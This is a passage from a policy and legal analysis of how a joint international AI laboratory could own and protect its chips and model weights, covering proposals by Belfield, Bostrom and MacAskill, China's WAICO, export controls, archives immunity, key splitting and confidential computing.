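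Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The American government would probably make the decisions itself after notifying or consulting the allies, who could withdraw if they were unhappy. Belfield refers to "jointly acquired" chips but does not say who would hold title to them.

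The allies would have even less power than Intelsat's members had in 1964, when Comsat needed other members' votes on budgets and contracts. Belfield thinks the arrangement would still be safer and less threatening to other countries than a purely American project, because it would be hard to persuade allies and companies to join a secret plan for a surprise attack. But he ranks it as less feasible than a national or private project.

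The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2025 that governments could avoid founding a new organization. Under his model, which he calls open global investment, private companies would develop the most advanced AI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The companies would own or rent the hardware. Bostrom thinks that relying on existing company and property law would make this more practical than a new CERN or Intelsat, especially if time is short.

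The weakness of this model is that a foreign government with 10 per cent of the shares would own none of the computers. The company's home state could also nationalize it, restrict foreign shareholders' votes or forbid it to serve foreign customers. Bostrom therefore wants additional protection against expropriation. An investor might be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty, but money would be a poor substitute for access to a powerful AI system.

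### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an international organization for AI but has not announced a joint laboratory. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

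WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. SESEC, a European office that follows technical standards in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that WAICO had 37 members by August. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance then.

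WAICO's priorities are to help developing countries use AI, match suppliers with countries that need their technology, and support the United Nations. SESEC mentions joint research and training but no shared data centre, so there is no hardware to own yet. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), written before the signing, gave WAICO one point out of five for institutional development because its charter, budget and decision rules were still undefined. The July agreement has supplied some of that structure. WAICO could later found a laboratory, but most of its members have limited technical capabilities, so China would probably have to supply the computers as well as the site.

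### What could happen on the first day

A joint laboratory can own its data centre, use machines lent by its members, rent machines from a cloud company, or leave the whole operation to a contractor. It can also combine these arrangements, for example by owning the chips and paying a contractor to run them. The table shows how a hostile government or company could interfere immediately under each arrangement.

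| Arrangement | Hostile member | Hostile host | Hostile supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization owns the data centre | Stops paying, but has no authority over the machines | Closes the site or cuts the power, probably in breach of the host agreement | Refuses repairs, software updates and new chips |
| Members lend national machines | Disconnects its own machines | Disconnects the machines on its territory | Refuses to serve one or more of the lenders |
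| The organization rents from a cloud company | Orders the company to close the account, if the company is under its law | Searches or seizes the company's servers | Closes the account |
| A contractor runs everything | Orders the contractor to stop, if the contractor is under its law | Withdraws permits, or visas for the contractor's staff | Withdraws its staff and locks the organization out |

Owning the data centre gives the organization the strongest legal position, but the host could still cut the power. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of one million people. Emergency generators that large would be very expensive, so a clause on emergency power like the one in EMBL's agreement with Italy would help the laboratory shut down safely, but not keep training.

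Lending national machines is cheaper at first because the members already own some of them. But a lent computer, unlike a component delivered to ITER, never becomes the organization's property. If five members each provided a fifth of the computing power and one disconnected, the engineers could probably restart from their last saved copy of the model, but the remaining work would take at least 25 per cent longer. A member could also threaten to disconnect shortly before an important training run finished.

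Spreading the work across countries would also slow training. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train on separate machines as on a single cluster. Abecassis and colleagues, however, expect concentrated computing to have only a marginal advantage, and engineers have found ways to reduce the communication between sites since the experiment. But even a modest loss of speed would matter to a project trying to match the leading companies.

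Renting computing hardware is the fastest way to start, and Abecassis and colleagues accept it for the early stages. They warn that a foreign provider could look at the laboratory's data, tamper with its models or cut off its access. A government can do some of this through the provider. A 2018 US law, for example, lets American authorities demand data that a US cloud company controls, even if the servers are abroad. The laboratory could object that its files are inviolable, but the company would have to decide whether to risk disobeying its own government.

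A contractor that runs everything creates a similar dependence, even if the organization owns every chip, because the contractor's engineers hold the passwords and know how to repair the cooling system. Intelsat dealt with this by setting an end date for Comsat's management contract. An AI laboratory should probably also have its own staff work alongside the contractor from the start, because the contractor's government could order the company to stop work long before any agreed handover.

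In Belfield's partnership, the United States would be the most powerful member, would host and guard the site, and would be home to the main suppliers. A new American government could exclude the allies' staff on its first day without seizing anybody's property. The allies could withdraw, but the machines would stay in the United States.

The allies would have some ways to retaliate, however, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that are essential to making advanced chips. Belfield thinks these allies might even be able to build a competing project with Canada and European countries. He considers this very much a second-best option for them, and notes that the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Withholding supplies would also take time to have an effect, because it would affect the next generation of chips rather than those already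 running in the United States.

### Immunity on somebody else's servers

An organization's immunity from execution covers a computer that it owns and keeps in a rented building, but not one that belongs to the landlord. If the laboratory trained a model on servers rented from a cloud company, and that company failed to pay its taxes or went bankrupt, bailiffs could seize the servers during training.

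The files on those servers might still be protected, since an archives clause like CERN's could give the laboratory grounds to demand its data back. But bailiffs who removed the machines would interrupt training whether or not they looked at the files.

States can close this gap by treaty. Italy's promises to EMBL, for example, cover buildings that Italy owns. A joint AI laboratory could ask its host to give the same protection to a separate, locked part of a commercial data centre. The agreement should also cover equipment that the organization uses but does not own, and prevent the landlord's creditors from removing it.

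### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

Estonia has obtained protection of this kind for servers abroad. It keeps many of its public records only in electronic form, and it suffered a large series of cyberattacks in 2007. It decided to store copies of its most important databases in another country so that the state could keep functioning after an attack or an occupation. On 20 June 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement on hosting Estonian data and information systems, an arrangement usually called a data embassy.

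The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives. It was uncertain whether this would cover servers in a data centre with no diplomats, so Estonia and Luxembourg made a separate agreement. It makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without prior approval from Estonia's authorized representatives. The agreement gives similar protection to the data and systems inside.

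These clauses would suit an AI laboratory well, but the precedent has limits. The Luxembourg government controls the data centre that houses the Estonian servers, so the state that made the commitments can carry them out there itself. A laboratory in a commercial data centre would need obligations from both the company and the host state. The agreement also binds only Luxembourg, so it does not prevent a third country from ordering one of its own companies to stop servicing the equipment.

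Nobody has tested the agreement against a hostile host either. Estonia and Luxembourg are both members of the EU and NATO, and Luxembourg has little to gain from copies of Estonia's land register. An AI system with military or commercial value would be much more tempting. The Estonian systems also use little electricity, while a laboratory's data centre could compete with local homes and factories for power. A host government might then face political pressure to break the agreement even if it did not object to the project itself.

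### Export controls

American export controls apply to a chip regardless of who owns it. The Export Administration Regulations cover American goods anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which can include processors that an American company designs and a Taiwanese factory makes.

Suppose a joint laboratory buys American chips for a data centre in France. Shipping them there is an export. Moving them to a second site in Switzerland would be a re-export, and giving them to another user within France could count as a transfer. Each step may require American permission, depending on the type of chip, the destination, the user and the purpose. Owning the chips does not exempt the laboratory from these requirements.

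The laboratory's immunity might protect it from prosecution if it moved the chips without permission, but it would not protect the shipping company or the supplier. American companies may also refuse to repair equipment they know was moved illegally. The American government can suspend or revoke an export licence without notice, and an AI laboratory that copied ITER's clause on export controls would accept this risk for its most important equipment.

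American chip export rules can change in less time than it takes to build a data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, which capped the number that many countries could receive. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the system. It has also changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. If WAICO built a data centre in Shanghai, American controls on China could restrict its supply of chips even if all 37 members owned it jointly.

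To strengthen international rules, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced processors. This is plausible because the supply chain is concentrated, with only one to three companies at many of its steps. But the same concentration would allow a supplier state to punish a joint laboratory for political reasons, so the laboratory would need the certifying body to be independent of any one supplier.

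Founders could ask the United States to grant, as a member or under a separate agreement, a standing licence that covers the project's sites and the normal movement of equipment between them. The licence should require long notice before any restriction takes effect. A hostile government could still break these terms, but it would have to do so openly, and the other members would have a legal claim rather than just a complaint about a licensing decision. The United States may refuse to give up this much control, so the founders should get its answer before they spend billions on a data centre.

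### Replacing the chips

AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and even a working chip can be too slow for competitive AI work. A magnet that ITER owns may remain useful for decades, but an AI laboratory that owns all its processors will soon need new ones. A reliable supply of future chips therefore matters more to the laboratory than owning its current ones.

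Abecassis and colleagues project the hardware cost of the world's leading AI computing cluster from a figure of $3 billion in 2025, assuming growth of 1.9 times a year:

*cost in 2028 = $3 billion × 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 ≈ $20.6 billion*

If a laboratory bought the leading cluster in 2025 and then lost its supplier, by 2028 its machine would have cost about 15 per cent as much as the new leader. The gap in computing power would be wider, because each dollar buys more computing power over time. This projection is uncertain, and its method has significant limitations. The laboratory might also fall behind more slowly if it found more efficient ways to train its models. But even if the cost of the leading cluster grew at half the projected rate, the laboratory would be well behind within a few years.

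A hostile government could therefore do serious damage by blocking the next order and waiting, without touching the existing machines. Members' contributions matter for the same reason, because they pay for replacement chips. The Centre for Future Generations suggests following CERN's original rule that members could not give notice to leave for seven years. That would cover almost two generations of chips, so the founders would need to budget for at least one complete replacement. The usual notice period of one to two years would cover between a quarter and half of a chip's useful life.

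Belfield recommends committing to buy the next generation of chips in advance, because other customers will already have ordered the current one. This would secure a place in the queue and give the supplier a reason to defend the project to its own government. It would not guarantee delivery, since such contracts often excuse a supplier if its government forbids the sale. The organization should therefore keep the money for the next purchase in its own fund, so it could turn to another supplier without waiting for its members' parliaments to approve funding.

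Finding another supplier would be difficult. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that compute currently depends, in practice, on American processors, and that reducing this dependence would require investment in the members' own semiconductor industries. Such investment takes many years and might never produce chips as good as the American ones. It could still be worthwhile if it let the members keep an existing model running after an embargo, even though they could no longer train a leading one.

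## Ownership and custody of model weights

A laboratory that loses its chips can run the same model on other chips if somebody will supply them, but it cannot run the model without the weights, the numbers produced by training. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* describes a finished model as two files, a small one with the model's structure and a much larger one with its weights. Anyone who has both files and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training.

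A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a departing member took a magnet from ITER, everyone would notice it was missing, but a member that copies the weights leaves the original in place. A court can order the member to delete its copy, but nobody can check every disk in the country to confirm that it did, and a court can't recall a file that has been put on the internet.

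Copying the weights can also protect the project. If the laboratory keeps a copy in a second country, a hostile host state cannot destroy its work by closing the site. But each additional copy increases the risk of theft even as it reduces the risk of loss, so founders have to decide how many copies to keep and who should hold them.

The founders of a joint project must also decide how to give members access to a finished model. Abecassis and colleagues leave this decision to the founders but list several options, including licensing the model to members, running it centrally for them and releasing it openly. If a licence includes a copy of the weights, a member can keep using the model after leaving the project. If the organization runs the model centrally, it can cut off a member that leaves, but a hostile host state could also cut off everyone else.

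### Copyright and database rights

Weights fit poorly into intellectual property law, most of which is older than trained models. Copyright protects works by human authors. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that weights probably have no copyright protection in most cases, because the US Copyright Office requires human creative control over a work. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the question as open. The people who train a model choose its data and algorithms, and a court might count those choices as authorship.

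Copyright owners may also have a claim on the weights if the file contains compressed copies of their books or photographs. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and lost this part of its case in November 2025. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the judge found that the weights did not store Getty's pictures and were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. The law firm CMS reports that in December the court gave permission to appeal. Immunity could protect a joint laboratory from a lawsuit like this, but probably not a company that ran the model for it.

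Other intellectual property rights give trained models little protection. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), a law firm's guide, finds that a trained model is not a database under the European Union's special database right and cannot be patented on its own unless it has a further technical effect.

### Trade secrets

Dreyfus recommends trade secret law for the weights instead, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) classifies them as trade secrets under American law. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the leading AI companies already rely on trade secrets more than on patents, because they don't want to reveal how their systems work.

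Trade secret protection would spare an international organization from having to prove that anybody wrote the weights. Mondaq's *Developing an IP strategy for protecting AI assets and outputs* explains that ownership of a trade secret depends on lawful possession rather than authorship. The organization would still have to keep the weights confidential through access controls and secrecy agreements.

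But trade secret law protects only against people who obtain the secret by "improper means", such as theft, bribery or breaking a duty of secrecy. A member that received the weights from the organization did not steal them, so the organization would have a claim only if the member had promised to keep them secret, or to delete them on leaving, and broke that promise. The organization would also have to enforce the promise against a state, which might have immunity in foreign courts and might control the courts at home. Trade secret protection would end if anybody published the weights.

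The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* argues that contract drafting is the last real line of defence. For a joint laboratory, the most important contract is the founding treaty. It should state that the weights belong to the organization, that members must keep them secret, and that a departing member must delete every copy. If one member broke these terms, the others would at least have a clear legal claim under the treaty. Without them, they might have to rely on several countries' laws.

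### Inviolable archives

The archives clause in CERN's protocol covers "all documents in whatever form". A British case about diplomatic archives suggests that such wording could include model weights.

In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), the chair of the Chagos Refugees Group wanted to use a leaked American embassy cable as evidence. Lord Mance accepted that archives include modern forms of storage such as computer disks, and that copies of archived documents are also inviolable. He quoted Eileen Denza, an expert on diplomatic law, who thinks inviolability should cover "all physical items storing information". A disk with model weights on it would qualify under her reading. But another definition he quoted refers to information or records "in words or pictures", and a government could argue that this excludes weights because they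 are numbers.

Founders can avoid an argument over whether model weights count as archives by naming the weights in the agreement. For example, under the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, all the data and information systems that Estonia stores in its data embassy count as its archives.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) obtained broader wording from Luxembourg in 2022. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025), written by two ICRC staff members, explains that the archives in the agreement include data and servers that the ICRC uses but does not own, and data that a service provider holds for it. Luxembourg also promised not to interfere "by cyber means", so its officials would break the agreement by hacking the servers, even without entering the building.

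A ban on confiscating an organization's "property and assets" may be less reliable for weights. Some scholars limit these words to things that can be legally owned, while others include anything the organization controls. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who report this disagreement, prefer the wider view, partly because lawyers have not settled whether anyone can own data. An agreement that lists weights as both archives and assets would avoid having to choose between the two views.

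### Copies outside the organization's control

An archives clause helps much less once a member has its own copy. Buchan and Tsagourias, whom Raab-Gray and Marelli cite, argue that data stop belonging to an organization if it shares them and gives up control, meaning the ability to open, change, delete or transfer them. In the Chagos case, Lord Sumption also thought that a document belonged to a mission's archives when the mission's staff controlled it, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary. Weights on a rented server would pass this test if the organization could delete them, but a copy on a departing member's own computers probably would not.

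*Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd* (1988) implies that a member that stole the weights would be in a weaker legal position than one that received them officially. The case arose when the Tin Council tried to keep its documents out of the lawsuits that followed its collapse. The House of Lords held that people could not use a document in court if they knew that nobody had authorized its release, but it found that the council had authorized the release of the documents in dispute.

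Publication can end the protection. The judges in the Chagos case allowed the cable as evidence partly because newspapers had already published it. Both cases were about evidence, so they are only a rough guide to how a court would treat someone running a leaked model.

A government could also claim that its own security overrides the clause. In 1946 a Canadian court convicted a man named Rose of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy, relying on documents that a defector had taken from the embassy. The court refused to treat the documents as immune, reasoning that a state has a right to preserve itself. Lord Mance called this decision controversial, but a host state that considered an AI model dangerous would probably cite it.

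### Forethought's draft treaty

Few proposals for a joint laboratory discuss the weights in detail. The main exception is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill modelled his proposed organization on Intelsat and added a draft treaty in plain English. He expects many of his specifics to be wrong, and Forethought does not currently plan to develop the idea further.

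The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Their organization would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, but would itself own the resulting models and other intellectual property. Half of its computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

In his summary of the proposal, MacAskill adds two safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. The data centres would have shutdown switches that the leaders of all the founding members could use. If technically feasible, the organization would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

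The treaty text includes neither safeguard, and it has no clauses on immunities, host-state agreements or withdrawal. It is only a sketch, so lawyers would presumably add them before any government signed. Without these clauses, the organization could own the models and still have no legal means of keeping officials away from the models.

### The American vote

The draft treaty bases votes on equity in the project. The United States gets 52 per cent and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Later members, including companies, can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies cannot vote.

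The United States can therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, which the founders can only just provide:

*52 + 15 = 67 per cent, compared with the 66.7 per cent required*

If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have about 1.9 per cent. If one of them refused, the founders' total would fall to about 65 per cent, and they would need votes from outside the founding group. But no major decision can pass without the United States, because all the other members together have at most 48 per cent. Major decisions include amending the treaty and enforcing it, so an American government could break the treaty and then vote against any response.

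The draft also leaves unclear whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If companies bought all the equity for sale and their shares did not count, the United States would have more than two-thirds by itself. It is similarly unclear whether non-member countries in good standing could vote.

| Shares that count | American share of the vote | Major decisions by the United States |
|---|---|---|
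| All shares | 52% | Needs almost 15 points more |
| All except the companies' 23% | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | Can decide alone |
| Founders' shares only | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | Can decide alone |

In the last two cases, the United States could release a model's weights or transfer the organization's intellectual property to an American company without anyone else's consent. MacAskill's summary includes a condition that would prevent this, which is that two-thirds of the founders must also agree to a major decision. The treaty text omits this condition.

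The only major decisions on the treaty's list are when to release weights and when to deploy a model, not who stores the weights or who holds the keys. Unless the founders add storage to the list, the United States could use an ordinary vote to order the organization to move every copy to an American site.

MacAskill gives the United States this much power because he thinks it would otherwise refuse to join. The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries would gain most of the benefits by influencing relatively few decisions. This argument is reasonable if the alternative is a purely American project, but it works only if the other founders can rely on the few limits they negotiate.

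### Dividing the key among nine founders

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, suggests in a footnote using Shamir's Secret Sharing. In practice, the organization would probably encrypt the large weights file and divide only the short key that opens it.

Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number. An organizer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and read off the secret. One point reveals nothing, because lines in every direction pass through it. If six shares are needed, the organizer uses a curve that takes six points to determine:

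*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵*

Here *s* is the secret key, and the organizer chooses the other five coefficients at random. The first founder receives f(1), the second receives f(2), and so on up to f(9). Any six founders can work out the curve and therefore the key, but five cannot. (Real systems use a special kind of whole-number arithmetic, so that five shares reveal nothing at all.)

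With nine founders and six shares required, three founders can leave and take their shares with them. The remaining six can still decrypt the weights, but only if they all agree. If four founders leave or refuse to cooperate, only five shares are left and nobody can open the file. Founders who worry more about theft than about obstruction could require more shares:

| Shares required | Founders the project can lose | Founders needed to block decryption |
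|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 of 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 of 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 of 9 | 0 | 1 |

Each founder holds one key share regardless of its equity, and decryption requires six of the nine shares. If the eight smaller founders held equal equity, four of them could block decryption with only 7.5 per cent of the votes combined. This is a strong check on the United States, but it would also let four unfriendly governments paralyse the project. The six-of-nine threshold seems a sensible compromise because the project could survive several departures and no single government could stop the work.

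Key shares do not expire when a member leaves. If three departing founders kept theirs, along with a copy of the encrypted file, they could open it with help from three of the remaining six. The organization could encrypt its files again with a new key, but the old shares would still open the old copy. To prevent this, at least four of the remaining six founders would have to destroy their old shares, which would leave at most five, one fewer than needed. Nobody could fully verify the destruction, since a share is a short number that someone could write down.

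MacAskill's shutdown switches have a similar problem. If each founder could use them alone, a single hostile government could stop the laboratory. The founders could require several governments to act together, but this would make it harder to respond to a sudden takeover. MacAskill thinks the United States might reject the switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the processors and destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. That would limit the damage any one government could do, but the processors owned by the United States would survive an American takeover.

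A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that a project involving many countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. The reply suggested limiting membership, demanding strong security and giving founders only encrypted parts of the weights. It added that some spread might be good because it would reduce the concentration of power. The founders would need to agree on whether they want any spread before designing the system, because the rules would be very different depending on the answer.

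### Weights on a working machine

Dividing the key protects a model in storage, but running the model normally requires loading decrypted weights into a computer's memory. The blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* explains that the operating system, the software that divides a server among customers, and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all access that memory. So can anyone who takes control of them. Training has the same weakness, and the weights exist at the training site before anyone can encrypt and distribute them.

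A laboratory would probably run its models almost all the time, because its researchers and members would need them every day. Whoever controlled the site could therefore often copy the weights without any of the founders' key shares.

Confidential computing is meant to reduce this risk. The processor keeps the weights and other data inside a protected area that the machine's operator should not be able to read. It can also prove cryptographically which software is running there. The founders could set their shares to release the key only to a machine that had given this proof, so the weights would be usable only inside the protected area.

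*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Stephen, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA extended this protection from ordinary processors to its AI chips, starting with its Hopper generation. In *What Is Confidential Computing?*, NVIDIA promises that data stay hidden even from the infrastructure's operator and privileged insiders. NVIDIA also reports that the protection slowed its newer Blackwell chips only slightly when they ran a model called Qwen 3.5. This is the manufacturer's own result, and it doesn't cover training a model. According to VentureBeat, the company has since extended the encryption to whole racks of its latest chips, called Rubin.

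Independent researchers are more cautious. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of NVIDIA's system, finds that the system's complexity gives attackers more opportunities and makes its guarantees harder to assess. Some of the software is also available only in a form that outsiders cannot easily inspect. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, researchers with physical access to the hardware have bypassed protections from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

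Confidential computing could still be worth using against dishonest administrators, ordinary hackers or a cloud company that receives a demand for its customer's files. It is much less convincing against a host government that occupies the building, because its best engineers can spend months working on the machines. The founders also have to trust the chipmaker, whose own government may be the one they are worried about. Abecassis and colleagues think better hardware security could eventually make it much harder for a computing provider to exploit its physical access, but a new laboratory should not assume this has already happened.

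### When an ordinary member leaves

Suppose the founders of MacAskill's organization have adopted his encryption plan, and a new Canadian government decides to leave. The treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, Canada could leave only if the founders had intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, and it would have to give at least a year's notice. During that year, it would keep its votes and its share of the key unless the founders had agreed otherwise.

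If Canada left, the organization would still own the models, and the other eight founders could still decrypt them, with two more key shares than they need. Major decisions would be harder. If Canada had held 1.9 per cent of the equity and nobody took it over, the remaining founders would have about 65 per cent of the votes and would need support from other countries. The draft has no rule on whether Canada would keep its share of the profits or receive a payment for it, as a departing member of Intelsat did.

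If Canada had only used the model through the organization's servers, the organization could end that access by closing Canada's account. Canada's scientists would still know how the laboratory had trained the model, regardless of the agreement's terms.

If the organization had given Canada a usable copy of the weights, it could ask Canada to delete the copy but would struggle to enforce the request. An archives clause might no longer protect the copy because the organization had given up control of it, and trade secret law would help only if Canada had promised to keep the weights secret. A Canadian court might also decline to hear the case against its own government.

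The treaty offers some economic leverage. Members may not train models using more than 10²⁷ operations in total without the organization's permission. A former member that did so would no longer be in good standing, and the members would exclude it from AI-related trade. But adapting an existing model takes far less computation than training a new one, so Canada could improve its copy without crossing the limit. The copy would gradually fall behind the laboratory's newer models, but a model good at finding software weaknesses, for example, could remain dangerous for years.

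The founders could prevent most of these problems by never giving members usable copies of the weights. As soon as a member gives notice that it will leave, the founders should replace the key, and they should end the member's access to the shutdown switches the same day.

### When the host orders a takeover

A takeover by the United States would be much harder to stop. If the president ordered the company running the American data centres to give federal officials full control, nothing in the draft treaty would keep the officials out or make the files inviolable. American law might provide some immunity if an earlier president had designated the organization, but the current president could revoke it. Officials might also be able to demand the files under the 2018 CLOUD Act without entering the building.

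The next few hours would matter most. If the models were running without confidential computing, officials could copy the weights from memory. The other founders could use the shutdown switches if these still worked and the officials had not disconnected them. Shutting down would interrupt the work in the United States, but it would not delete any copy already made.

If the founders stopped the machines in time, the Americans would have only encrypted files and one share of the key. They would need five more shares, which the other founders could refuse to provide. The split key would therefore work well against a takeover that the founders noticed early, but it would give no protection against a government that had secretly copied the weights months before.

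The organization could not easily respond by vote, because enforcing the treaty is a major decision and the United States has enough votes to block it. Stronger clauses would improve the other founders' legal position. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg provides for compulsory arbitration much like that in CERN's protocol. Ending the agreement requires 24 months' notice, and Luxembourg must then hand over the data and equipment only to Estonia's representative. A similar clause could oblige the United States to return the weights, and Denza's reading of diplomatic law would also forbid it to use them in the meantime. However, American officials could still keep a copy after returning every disk.

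The other founders would have a better chance of continuing the project than of recovering the weights. Together they would hold eight shares of the key, two more than they needed, and up to half of the organization's computers. They would also need a recent encrypted copy of the weights outside the United States, but the draft treaty does not require one.
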